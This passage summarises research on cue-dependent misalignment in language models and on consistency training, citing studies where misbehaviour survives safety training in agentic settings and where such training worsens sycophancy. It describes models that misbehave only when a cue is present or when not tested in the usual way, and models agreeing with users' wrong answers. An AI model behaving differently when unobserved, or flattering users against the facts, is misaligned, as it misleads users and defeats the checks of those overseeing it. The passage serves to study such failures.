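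When harmful training examples share a feature that harmless ones lack, a model can fit the data better by learning an exception than by learning one rule. Dubiński and colleagues think this is how cue-dependent misbehaviour arises. Later training may remove the behaviour where developers look for it and leave it elsewhere. They cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training eliminated misalignment from chat-like tests, while up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

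Developers can also train directly against differences between contexts. *Consistency training* rewards a model for giving similar outputs to related prompts, or across different ways of generating an answer. This is different from pushing a model towards coherence in the sense of expected utility theory. The software model is already coherent in that sense, but consistency training would still push it to treat requests with and without the cue alike if the training prompts included the cue.

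Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on 108 models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced emergent misalignment, but they made sycophancy worse, which here meant agreeing with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs.

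Part of the explanation is mathematical. Some of the methods generate several answers to a prompt, score them, and train the model on the highest-scoring one. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. Picking the highest-scoring answer makes misalignment more likely if η rises with s, and less likely if η falls. If η rises, generating more answers makes the problem worse. However, Africa and Mani found that much of the reduction in emergent misalignment came from training the models on their own outputs, even without selection.

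*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies the idea to cues. It takes models that have learned to misbehave when given a particular instruction, records their answers without the instruction, and trains them to give the same answers when it is present. The developers choose which answers to train on. If they instead trained the models to repeat the answers given with the instruction, the models would learn to misbehave with or without it, and their preferences could be just as coherent.
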